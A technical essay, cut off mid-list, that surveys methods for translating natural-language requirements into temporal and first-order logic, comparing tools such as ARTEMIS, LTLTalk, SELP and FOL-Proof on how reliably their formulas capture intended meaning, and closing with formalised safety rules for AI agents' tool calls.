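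People who write an ambiguous sentence can usually say which reading they meant, but sometimes they can't because they never considered the case. Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most software is like this. Galois formalises and verifies systems for clients, and when Dodds asks them whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical answer is that they haven't thought about that situation.

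Dodds's main example is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained standard and a great many implementations. PDF readers try to open faulty files, and each repairs them slightly differently. Dodds and his colleagues could not classify most of the files in a large collection as clearly good or clearly bad. After several years of work, their formal specification matched neither what existing readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do. Dodds expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, but not to settle what people want the software to do.

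An LTL formula cannot leave a case open, because every trace either satisfies it or doesn't. If a team has never discussed whether one approval covers a second deletion, whoever writes the formula decides for them, perhaps without noticing. Grading a model against that formula then measures whether the model guessed the same way.

A fairer test uses only what the team has decided. Suppose they agree that the agent must never act before the first approval, and that it may act whenever it has a new approval for each action. A candidate is compatible with these decisions if it permits every trace that C permits and forbids every trace that A forbids, which means that C entails it and it entails A. Both A and C pass. Readings B and D fail because they forbid traces that C permits. B forbids the idle trace, and D forbids h, a, –, ….

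One could reply to Dodds that the lack of a decision is a reason to formalise, since formalising can make people decide. He partly agrees, calling it a cliché of the field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. Prasad and colleagues found a similar use for their tool, in which people accept or reject example behaviours. If someone's answers eliminate every candidate formula, their wishes may be inconsistent, which they would not have learned by accepting a model's first answer.

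The reply works better for one short rule than for a web browser. The approval rule has two propositions and only a few cases that matter, which a team could settle in a meeting. Dodds's objection still applies to the words inside the propositions. People may not agree on whether sending an email or overwriting a backed-up file counts as "irreversible", just as they don't agree on exactly which PDFs are valid.

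## ARTEMIS: asking people about behaviours on which candidates differ

People who can't check a formula can often say whether a system should be allowed to behave in a particular way. In surveys by Greenman and colleagues, people made far fewer mistakes judging traces than writing formulas. When two candidate formulas are not equivalent, a tool can therefore show whoever wrote the requirement a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids, and ask whether the system may behave that way. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, which chooses these traces so that a few answers can decide among hundreds of candidates.

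### Turning a failed check into a question

For candidates P and Q, the tool asks a model checker for a trace that satisfies

(P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q).

If there is no such trace, the candidates are equivalent and there is nothing to ask. Otherwise, exactly one of them permits the trace. The person accepts or rejects the trace, and the tool discards the candidate that doesn't match their answer, so it needs no reference formula.

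For example, readings A (one approval is enough) and C (each action needs a new approval) differ on the trace h, a, a, –, …, so the tool could ask: "A human gives an approval, and the agent then takes two irreversible actions. Is this allowed?"

Someone might reply that it depends on whether the human approved both actions. This would be useful because none of the four readings records which action the human approved, but a tool that accepts only "yes" or "no" couldn't record it.

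The trace also has to be possible in the real system, or the question will confuse people. The tool can ensure this by adding the system's constraints to the query, as the earlier equivalence tests did with the assumption θ.

### LTLTalk compares two candidates at a time

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, a tool of this kind for a simulated robot that picks up coloured items on a grid. The user types a command and steers the robot through one example. LTLTalk then looks for formulas that fit the example and match the words of the command. It takes the two best-ranked candidates and draws a short, simple scene on which they differ.

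The candidates for the command "take one red item from 7,4" were to take one red item, to take one item of any colour, to take every red item, and to take every red item after crossing a wet tile. LTLTalk first showed the robot taking a green item. The user rejected this, which removed the second candidate. It then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepted this, which removed the last two.

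Gavran and colleagues ran ten commands five times each, with five candidates per run. The intended formula was among the candidates in 38 of the 50 runs but ranked first in only 15. After an average of 2.4 questions, LTLTalk ended with the intended formula in all 38 runs where it was a candidate.

In the other 12 runs, LTLTalk still asked questions and returned a formula. One failed command was to get one item from each of two places. Even when the researchers allowed longer formulas, LTLTalk returned one that required the robot to visit the places in a particular order, which the command did not mention.

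Comparing pairs can also take many questions, because an answer may remove only one candidate. Suppose the approval rule's author means D, which requires an approval at the same step as each action, and the tool starts by comparing A with B. The only trace that separates them is one where nothing ever happens. The author accepts it, which removes B but leaves A, C and D. Comparing A with C then removes A, and comparing C with D removes C. Four candidates have taken three questions, and n candidates can take n − 1.

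### Settling four readings with two answers

A better first question is whether the agent may take two actions after one approval, because A and B permit this while C and D forbid it. Either answer rules out two readings, and one more question decides between the other two.

| Answer to h, a, a, –, … | Readings left | Next trace | If accepted | If rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A, B | –, … (nothing ever happens) | A | B |
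| Rejected | C, D | h, a, –, … | C | D |

ARTEMIS looks for traces like the first one. For each possible trace, it considers how many candidates permit it and how many forbid it, and prefers the trace for which the smaller of these two numbers is largest. That smaller number is the fewest candidates the answer can remove. If every trace splits the candidates in half, narrowing n candidates to one takes about log₂ n questions, or about ten for 1,000 candidates.

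An even split isn't always possible. Suppose the n candidates require the first approval to come at exactly step 1, exactly step 2, and so on. No trace satisfies more than one of them, so each rejection removes only one candidate, and n − 1 questions may again be necessary. If instead each candidate entails the next, an even split is possible because there is always a trace that the weaker half permits and the stronger half forbids.

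Mendoza and colleagues argue that bad cases are rare. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n candidates into those that permit a trace and those that forbid it, and when n is large, almost all of these divisions are close to even. They conclude that the number of questions grows with log n for almost all candidate sets. But the candidates a language model writes for one sentence are closely related, so they don't form a random set. The experiments below are better evidence that few questions are enough in practice.

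### Splitting a requirement into parts

A trace with many variables is hard to judge, no matter how well the tool chooses it. Two earlier tools split requirements into smaller parts, but they asked people to check pieces of formulas instead of traces.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) shows the user which phrase produced which piece of the formula. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the tool wrote G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The intended formula was G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b at the same step or the next one. Once the user corrected that piece, the language model got the whole formula right. On 36 sentences that five experts wrote to be difficult, such corrections raised the number of correct formulas from 16 to 31. The language model dates from 2022, so a current one would probably need less help. The bigger limitation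 is that the user has to know that b ∨ X b is the right piece.

In nl2spec, a language model assembles the corrected pieces and can make new mistakes in doing so. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) introduced SynthTL in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*. SynthTL arranges the pieces in a tree and combines them by fixed rules. They used it to formalise three parts of a specification for a hardware bus, the longest of which has 643 words. Each part took between 81 and 117 inspections, but the formulas inspected were on average 2–3% as long as the full one. Given correct pieces for the same three parts, nl2spec never assembled them correctly.

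ARTEMIS also splits the requirement, but it asks people about traces. Mendoza and colleagues explain it with the rule that an autopilot must "latch" a pull-up if the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits while the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed.

1. A language model divides the rule into phrases and writes candidates for each one in a structured English such as FRETish. "Exceeding sensor limits" gets two: "upon limit" (only the first step over the limit) and "whenever limit" (every such step). The phrase about the pull-up gets nine, including "immediately", "at the next point" and "eventually".
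2. The person confirms that the phrases leave nothing out and that each could fit a field of the structured language.
3. ARTEMIS assigns each candidate phrase a small formula, called a proxy, that leaves out the variables of the phrases above it in the tree. The proxy for "immediately" is just *pullup*, and the proxy for "at the next point" is X *pullup*.
4. The person accepts or rejects traces for one phrase at a time. ARTEMIS chooses each trace to remove about half of the remaining candidates for that phrase.
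5. ARTEMIS joins the surviving phrases into one structured sentence and translates it into LTL by fixed rules.

In the published example, three answers narrow the nine candidates for the pull-up to one. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight candidates, so some other answers would require a fourth question.

A proxy works because it agrees with the full formula in a suitable situation. For example, if nothing fails and the aircraft exceeds the limit only at the first step, the full formula G(¬*fail* ∧ *limit* → X *pullup*) requires only a pull-up at the second step, which is what X *pullup* means. If the person rejects a trace that satisfies X *pullup*, ARTEMIS can discard every full formula that contains this candidate.

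The definition only requires a proxy to agree with the full formula in at least one situation. In principle, two candidates could therefore have the same proxy but differ when, for example, a failure occurs halfway through. ARTEMIS could not then ask about the difference.

Splitting the requirement into phrases leaves fewer variables in each trace and lets ARTEMIS find a balanced trace with much less computation. It does not reduce the number of questions much. With N phrases and K candidates for each, there are Kᴺ combinations, and choosing among them takes about log₂ Kᴺ questions. This equals N log₂ K, the total for handling the phrases separately.

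### What the evaluation measured

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five datasets. Four of the datasets cover a medical ventilator (121 requirements), robots in the nuclear industry (46), an indoor positioning system from Thales (22) and a Lockheed Martin autopilot (15). The fifth, DeepSTL, is a mixed set of 14. Experts supplied the formulas they considered plausible, as many as 64 for one ventilator requirement.

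In the accuracy test, each method wrote ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if any of them was equivalent to any plausible formula. The baselines included nl2spec, SynthTL, a fine-tuned model and direct translation into LTL. Across all datasets, ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best baseline with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. The gap was wider for longer formulas. On the harder robot requirements, ARTEMIS succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4.1, while every baseline scored zero.

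This measure suits a tool that asks questions, because the right formula only has to be somewhere on the list. But it also favours ARTEMIS, because all the plausible formulas could be written in the structured language that ARTEMIS used for that dataset. A reasonable reading outside that language would have counted as wrong. One baseline received a list of the corresponding LTL templates, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

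For the second test, the researchers gave ARTEMIS and LTLTalk the same candidates and counted the traces needed to reach a plausible formula.

| | LTLTalk | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for one requirement | 93 | 11 |
| Average length of a trace, in steps | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Average time to generate traces | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest time to generate traces | under 5 minutes | about 41 minutes |

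ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it needed 2.52 times fewer, and the largest reduction on any requirement was 10.83 times. Its traces also had fewer variables, 3.3 on average.

A program simulated the user by accepting or rejecting each trace according to an expert's formula, and it never made a mistake. "Effort" here therefore means the number of traces, not the time or concentration a person would need to judge them. The researchers did not count the effort of checking how ARTEMIS had split each requirement, which they considered negligible because there were fewer than four phrases, all copied from the original text. That is plausible for short requirements, but only a study with real users could confirm it.

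### How correct answers can lead to a wrong formula

The questions lead to the right formula only if it is among the candidates. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14%), the language model wrote no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates before counting questions so that every search could succeed, but an engineer with a new requirement would not have those formulas to add.

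The person may get no warning that the right formula is missing. Suppose whoever wrote the approval rule wants one approval to be enough, but at an earlier step than the first action. They accept h, a, a, –, … and then accept the trace where nothing happens, so the tool returns A. Both answers are correct, but A also permits the trace ah, –, …, in which the approval and the action happen together. All four readings permit that trace, so the tool would never show it to them.

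The person's answers also cannot eliminate every candidate. At least one remaining candidate permits each distinguishing trace and at least one forbids it, so at least one candidate survives either answer. A tool could reduce the risk of accepting a wrong formula by continuing after the last distinguishing question and showing a few traces that the surviving formula permits and a few that it forbids, with ah, –, … among them.

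Asking fewer questions saves effort and makes the result more reliable, because a single wrong answer removes the intended formula. The researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study misjudged 3% of traces, though they were comparing traces with formulas rather than with English. If someone made independent mistakes at that rate, they would answer 11 questions without an error about 72% of the time, but 93 questions only about 6% of the time.

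### Letting language models answer the questions

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a language model. It collects four candidate formulas by running two models at two levels of randomness each. For each candidate, it finds finite traces that only that candidate permits, and finite traces that the candidate forbids but another permits. A language model judges which traces fit the English, and the models that wrote the formulas use its verdicts to revise them. The idea is that judging one behaviour is easier for a model than writing a complete formula, as it seems to be for people.

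The benefit over ordinary prompting was modest. Across six versions of four benchmarks, the system's accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below to 5.4 points above the average for the same models given five examples and no feedback. One reason is that the generators often agreed, so the system had no question to ask. On a benchmark of robot instructions, all four generators' formulas meant the same thing from the start for 86.7% of sentences. If they all agree on a wrong formula, the system doesn't ask about it. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because they found the models agreed on a right answer much more often than on a wrong one.

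The generators disagreed far more about 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, and agreed in meaning on only a quarter of them. These laws have no reference formulas, so the researchers took the shortest trace that each final formula forbids and judged for themselves whether it broke the law. It did for 89 of the 106 formulas they checked (84%).

This test can show that a formula is too strong, but it can't detect one that is only too weak, because every trace such a formula forbids breaks the rule. If the approval rule means C and the system returns A, the shortest trace that A forbids is an action with no approval. Any rater would call that a violation, so A would pass despite being too weak. To catch that mistake, the raters would also have to judge traces that the formula permits, which Saha and colleagues suggest for future evaluations.

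## Checks without a reference: voting, round trips and derived readings

An equivalence test compares two formulas, but neither has to be a reference. A new requirement usually has no reference formula, and asking people about traces takes time. Researchers have therefore tried comparing a model's formula with what software can produce on its own: more formulas from the same model, a second formula made from an English description of the first, or readings that a grammar derives from the requirement's sentence.

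### Voting by meaning

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *SELP*, use voting to translate commands for drones and robot arms:

1. A language model explains and rephrases the command 20 times, to make the order of events explicit.
2. A model fine-tuned to write LTL samples ten formulas for each paraphrase, which gives 200 in total.
3. Spot's equivalence test sorts the formulas into groups with the same meaning.
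4. The system outputs a formula from the largest group.

Grouping translations by meaning can change which one wins the vote. Suppose a model translates the approval rule ten times and writes ¬a W h three times, G(a → O h) twice, ¬a U h four times and G(a → h) once. If only identical formulas are grouped, ¬a U h wins with four votes. But ¬a W h and G(a → O h) are equivalent, so together they have five votes, and reading A (no action before the first approval, which may never come) wins.

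| Share of formulas that were correct | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Moving blocks on a table | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| OSM (crowdsourced commands) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World (crowdsourced commands) | 91.0% | 96.0% |

On the drone commands, voting removed more than four fifths of the errors. Some of the gain may come from the paraphrases, because Wu and colleagues do not state whether the version without voting also rephrased the command.

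Votes can still split between formulas that mean the same thing in practice. One formula in the paper has the form G(p → X q) ∧ G(p → F ¬p), where p and q mean that the drone is at the first or the second place. The second half requires the drone to leave the first place eventually. A drone can't be in two places at once, so G(p → X q) already ensures this. Spot isn't given this fact, so it would put the full formula and G(p → X q) in different groups. Running the test under the assumption G ¬(p ∧ q) would put them in the same group.

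Bayless and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services, apply a similar idea to written policies. Their system can formalise a text several times and check whether the results are equivalent. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) describes how the system turns a policy into rules, each with a formal expression and alternative wordings in English. Amazon offers the approach as Automated Reasoning checks in its Bedrock service.

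### Why agreement is not correctness

Wu and colleagues argue that a model which is right more than half the time gives high confidence once it votes. That holds if its mistakes are independent. Suppose three translators are each right on 80% of sentences. The chance that at least two of them are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If all three translators misread the same 20% of sentences in the same way, they always agree, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Voting can also do worse than a single translator. If each translator misreads 20% of sentences, and exactly two make the same mistake on every misread sentence, the majority is wrong on 30% of sentences.

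| How the mistakes fall | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| On the same 20% of sentences | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Always on exactly two translators | 70% | 70% | 100% |

(The table assumes that translators who misread the same sentence write equivalent wrong formulas.)

Sampling one model many times has a similar limit. With 200 samples, the vote nearly always returns the model's most common formula for that sentence, so more samples can't help where that formula is wrong. For example, a model might get 60 out of 100 sentences right in 95% of its samples. For each of the other 40, it might repeat one wrong formula in 95% of its samples and be right in the rest. It would be right 59% of the time, and voting would raise that to 60%. The large gains in *SELP* show that its model's mistakes mostly varied from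 sample to sample.

Other measurements are less encouraging. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to translate sentences into signal temporal logic (STL), sampling five formulas for each. The translations were wrong 77.8% of the time when the samples disagreed and 37.5% of the time when all five agreed. The model's overall error rate was 48%, so the samples must have agreed on about three quarters of the sentences, and on a wrong formula for more than a quarter of all sentences. If the samples' errors had been independent, all five would have agreed on at most about 6% of sentences.

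Some of those errors may come from the benchmark, where 114 instructions have conflicting reference formulas. Even so, disagreement was a much more reliable sign of an error than agreement was of a correct formula.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) asked three small models from different companies whether first-order logic formulas matched their English sentences. Some formulas were correct, and others contained one deliberate change. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

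| Test set | Best single judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 96.5% | 81.0% |
| LongFaithCheck | 74.4% | 63.4% |

The majority vote did worse than the best judge every time because it accepted too many wrong formulas. On LongFaithCheck, a set of long sentences, the best judge rejected half of the altered formulas, while the majority rejected only 27%. In a related test on formulas written by language models, the other two judges rejected at most about a tenth of the wrong ones, so they could outvote the best judge.

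This experiment measures shared errors in judging formulas, not in writing them. Anyone with a benchmark and Spot could run a more direct test by having several models translate the same sentences and counting how often they write equivalent wrong formulas.

### Withholding doubtful formulas

A translator that can decline to answer may be more useful than one that always outputs its best guess. Wang and colleagues give each formula a doubt score from 0 to 1, which is the average of two measures. The first is the share of the five samples that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. For the second, one language model describes the formula in English and another rates how badly that description matches the original instruction.

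They group the samples by rewriting formulas into a standard form rather than by using automata. The rewriting handles reordered parts and De Morgan's laws, which turn a negated "and" into an "or" of negations. Rules of this kind miss some equivalences, such as that between F p and F F p, so some groups may be smaller than they should be.

The system returns a formula only if its doubt score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use *n* sentences with known reference formulas and choose a risk budget α. They take the highest threshold that satisfies

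(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where E is the number of wrong formulas that the threshold would let through. With 200 sentences and a budget of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong formulas. This method is called conformal risk control.

The theorem guarantees that the formula for a new sentence has at most an α chance of being both wrong and accepted by the system, averaged over possible calibration sets. The new sentence must be exchangeable with the calibration sentences, which roughly means that they all come from the same source in random order. "Wrong" means not equivalent to the benchmark's reference, so any mistakes in the references also affect the guarantee.

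The budget does not limit the share of accepted formulas that are wrong, which matters more to someone about to install one. With a 10% budget on the STL data, the system accepted 34.7% of formulas. If it used its whole budget, 29% of the accepted formulas (10/34.7) would be wrong. That is better than the 48% without selection, but a user could easily mistake the 10% budget for the error rate of accepted formulas.

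On ordinary LTL, GPT-5.2 got between 50% and 65% of formulas wrong, depending on how many propositions they contained. With a 10% budget and all the LTL sentences pooled for calibration, no threshold qualified, so the system withheld everything, which is reasonable for a safety rule.

Wang and colleagues also kept the thresholds fixed and tested them on STL sentences with a different number of propositions from the calibration sentences. The rate of accepted errors exceeded the 10% budget in four of six tests and reached 15.1%. A filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions brought three of those four under 10%. Even without this change in the sentences, two of three tests exceeded the budget, at 12.5% and 13.7%. These two results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over many calibration sets, but a team that calibrates once could still exceed the budget.

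### Round trips

A round-trip check translates a formula back into English, formalises that English again, and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tried this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. Each translation was a separate call to a language model, with a fixed vocabulary and no memory of the other calls.

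They used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to compare the formulas. The solver looks for values of the variables that make one formula true and the other false, whereas the automata test looks for a whole trace on which the two formulas differ.

When the formulas differed, a language model looked for the first of the three translations that had changed the meaning. The system redid that step and everything after it, for up to three rounds.

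| Rules | Translator | Equivalent at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which step was at fault. It chose the first translation in 83% of traffic cases and 97% of wildlife cases, largely because it was prompted to check that step first.

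These pass rates measure agreement between the two formulas, not accuracy. The repair loop stops as soon as the formulas agree, so it raises agreement directly, but it raises accuracy only if the original formula also improves. Amrollahi and colleagues state that passing does not guarantee correctness, and give the example of a first translation that drops a condition, which the last translation then also omits.

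The weakness is more general than that example suggests, because the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first translation. Suppose the approval rule is meant as reading A, but the model writes ¬a U h, which requires an approval to come eventually. An accurate description of this formula is "A human must eventually approve, and until then the agent must not take an irreversible action." Translating that sentence accurately gives ¬a U h again, so the formula passes. If the second and third translations are perfect, every formula passes, whether it is right or wrong.

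A round trip can therefore expose a wrong formula only when a later step goes wrong or happens to undo the first mistake. Clark and Katz used small language models to measure how often this happens. On ProofWriter, formal round trips rejected only 22% of deliberately altered formulas and also rejected 10% of correct ones. On PrOntoQA, they rejected only 16% of altered formulas and 6% of correct ones. On the long sentences of LongFaithCheck, they rejected nearly all formulas, including 99% of the correct ones.

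Failing the round trip may still be a useful warning, because a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again. To test this, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate model compare each original rule with the English description of its formula, and counted the rule as drifting if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, 23 of the 75 rules that failed the round trip had drifted (31%), compared with 57 of the 378 that passed (15%). These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Failing rules drifted twice as often, but about seven in ten of the drifting rules had passed. The comparison model is small and easily misled by overlapping words, so these figures are only a rough guide to real errors.

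### An audit of medical-device requirements

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied the same round-trip check to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into one set of SMT formulas with 85 shared variables, and all 64 passed. For a pump that delivers pain relief, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first, and the other nine passed after one round of repair.

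The researchers also altered requirements in ways based on reports of real faults, such as a suppressed alarm or a wrong limit. The solver found a difference from the original formula in 249 of 256 cases (97.3%). In a second test, they put a plausible defect into the English text of each of the 64 requirements and had the model formalise it again. The solver detected 63 of the 64 defects. None of the defects made the requirements contradict one another, so a consistency check would have missed all of them.

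The solver compared each altered formula with the original, which served as a reference, so these detection rates do not show that a round trip catches wrong formulas. Without the reference, an altered formula could have passed its own round trip. The results show that the formulas are detailed enough to reflect small changes in a requirement, which is useful when a team edits its requirements later.

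When the model formalised each of the same 64 requirements five times with more randomness, 12 of them produced formulas that were not all equivalent. The published averages imply that these 12 produced about four different formulas each in five attempts. One cause was a pair of requirements about detecting air in the blood line, which set different thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min" but leave unclear which applies at exactly 200. A round trip cannot reveal this kind of ambiguity, because the first formula already expresses just one reading and its English description states that reading clearly.

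Hall and Eiers then gave the model the values on which its formulas disagreed and had it rewrite the 12 requirements until all the sampled formulas agreed. The rewritten requirements are clearer, but the model chose what they mean, so the system shows them to a person for review.

The formulas in this audit describe one moment at a time. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that a requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on the current state. Encoded this way, with h marking the moment of approval, the approval rule would be reduced to "if the agent acts, a human is approving", which is reading D. It would probably pass a round-trip check, because both formulas would omit the history.

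One remedy is to compare the English description with the original sentence. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) do this in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* for conditions that Java programs should satisfy. Their tool, Monty, uses a language model to check whether each clause of the original appears in the description, and vice versa. In one example, a formula excluded inserting an item at the very end of a list, and the comparison flagged the phrase "less than the list size" in its description. With a fairly small model, 75% of the returned formulas were correct on one dataset and 64% on a second. Combining this check with automatic tests of the program raised those shares to 91.6% and 85%.

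The comparison can also miss faults. Another formula in the same example got a perfect score, although the program tests showed that it failed when the inserted item was empty. Monty thus replaces an exact test with a fallible one, but the new test uses the original sentence, which the exact test does not.

### Readings derived by a grammar

FOL-Proof avoids asking a language model for the second opinion. Clark and Katz use the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand, to derive possible meanings from the sentence. For "Every student saw a teacher", there are two:

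- ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ saw(x, y))), where different students may have seen different teachers.
- ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → saw(x, y))), where one teacher was seen by every student.

An adapter uses fixed rules to turn each analysis into a first-order formula, and an SMT solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of these. If it is, FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula. If FOL-Proof has searched all the readings it can handle and found no equivalent, it rejects the formula. Otherwise it abstains, for example when the grammar cannot parse the sentence or the solver runs out of time.

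Certification rests on an explicit assumption: every reading that the grammar and adapter produce must be an acceptable interpretation of the sentence.

On the types of sentence in the three test sets above, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one, over 64,000 formulas in all. However, the correct formulas in ProofWriter seem to be ones that FOL-Proof had already certified, which would explain its perfect acceptance rate there. In a separate run on ProofWriter's correct translations, it certified 78% and abstained on the rest.

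On formulas that language models wrote, the method's verdicts matched the benchmarks at least 99.7% of the time. It wrongly accepted 10 formulas on LongFaithCheck and 42 on PrOntoQA, and these errors show where the assumption fails. For some sentences of the form "Some A is not P", it certified "No A is P", a reading that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. Clark and Katz suggest that accuracy would be 100% if such cases counted as ambiguity. That would be too lenient for a safety rule, because someone who writes "Some actions are not reversible" does not mean that no action is reversible.

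Even two natural readings of the same requirement can have very different consequences. "A human must approve every irreversible action" could require one particular person to approve every such action, or allow a different person to approve each one. A method that accepts any grammatical reading would certify both, so someone still has to choose between them.

When a task needs many formulas, abstaining on one can also leave the whole task undone. Clark and Katz used certified formulas to answer logic questions, and answered a question only if every sentence in it had been certified. All the answers were correct, but the system answered only 25.5% of the questions on the ProofWriter benchmark, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker.

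The benchmarks are mostly simple, regular sentences, and each benchmark needed its own adapter settings, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model and tested on benchmark cases. A company's safety policy would need similar preparation. The logic also has no temporal operators, so the method can't yet check an LTL formula. FRET similarly uses fixed rules to derive temporal formulas from sentences, but only from sentences in its restricted English.

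FOL-Proof can also send a rejected formula back to the language model. In a test on 500 rejected formulas, asking the model again produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases, and giving it a short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%. Showing it the grammar's readings raised the rate to 62.6%, but a model that copies one of those readings no longer provides an independent reading of the sentence.

### Scores learned from equivalence verdicts

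Reference formulas can also help check sentences that have no reference, by providing training data. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 2,591 SMT translations of problems with known references and labelled each by an exact equivalence test. They added 732 deliberately damaged references, for example with ">" changed to "<", keeping only those that were no longer equivalent to the original but still produced the same solver answer. They then trained a language model to judge whether a formula matches its problem, using its probability of answering "yes" as the score. Once trained, the model needs only the problem and the formula.

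Singh and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct formula scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 950 formulas written by language models, the trained scorer reached 0.961 and a vote among five samples reached 0.863. On another set of formulas, a round trip reached only 0.578. Almost a third of the 950 formulas came from problems whose text also appeared in the training data, but excluding them lowered the trained scorer's AUROC only slightly, to 0.955.

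The scorer's advantage shrank on six unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.964. Better scores also did not always lead to better choices. When the researchers used the scorer to pick one of five formulas for solving a problem, the answers were slightly less accurate than those from a simple vote among all five.

The scorer learns what its references contain, including their conventions and any mistakes people made in writing them. Singh and colleagues tested it on a set of disputed formulas for which a panel of language models had voted on what the original problem meant. The scorer was better than an ordinary language-model judge at predicting equivalence to the reference (0.907 against 0.654) but worse at predicting the panel's view of the meaning (0.679 against 0.778). On these cases, training on equivalence labels made the scorer better at predicting the reference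 than the apparent meaning, though the panel's view is only a stand-in for what a human author meant.

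## How safety rules for AI agents are formalised and checked

Companies usually write the rules for an AI agent in ordinary English, in a policy document or the agent's instructions. Several research systems now turn these texts into formal rules that software can enforce. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe agent behaviour, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) likewise expects that once AI can find proofs about software in general, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

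Four systems show how researchers translate safety requirements into formal rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about an agent's tool calls (requests to run a program, such as "look up this order"). *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes checking an agent's plan against formal rules before the agent acts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes generating rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding which requests to allow. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which writes rules for robots.

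| System | Source text | Formal language | Who or what judges the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Customer-service policies | Rules with words such as "before", which software turns into first-order logic | The researchers, for the two rules below |
| Soteria | Policies such as an airline's cancellation rules, and descriptions of the tools | First-order logic over tool calls | People, clause by clause |
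| Cedar pipeline | The agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents | Cedar | A language model |
| RoboGuard | Three short rules and the robot's map | LTL | No separate judge while the robot runs |

None of the checks in the last column compares two formulas.

### One customer-service rule, from sentence to formula

Agent-C's examples come from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark's retail policy requires the agent to confirm the user's ID, "by email or name+zip", before proceeding with any task. LTL cannot always express rules that link data in different tool calls, so for now we assume that each session involves one customer and one order, and that the agent makes one tool call per step.

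Let t mean that the agent performs a task, e that a lookup by email finds a user ID, and z that a lookup by name and zip code finds one. The sentence then has the same shape as reading A of the approval rule:

¬t W (e ∨ z), or equivalently G(t → O(e ∨ z)).

Kamath and colleagues' formal rule for this sentence covers one tool, `get_order_details`. Before calling it, the agent must have called `find_user_id_by_email` and got back the ID of the order's owner. The rule also requires the order to exist, which adds nothing if only existing orders have owners. With d for "the agent reads the order details" and m for "a lookup by email finds the order's owner", the rule becomes G(d → O m).

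Comparing the two formulas requires two assumptions that connect their vocabularies. Reading order details is a task, so d implies t, and a lookup that finds the owner is a successful lookup, so m implies e. Three traces then separate the formulas:

- In z, d, –, …, the customer gives a name and zip code, and the agent reads the order. The sentence permits this and the formal rule forbids it.
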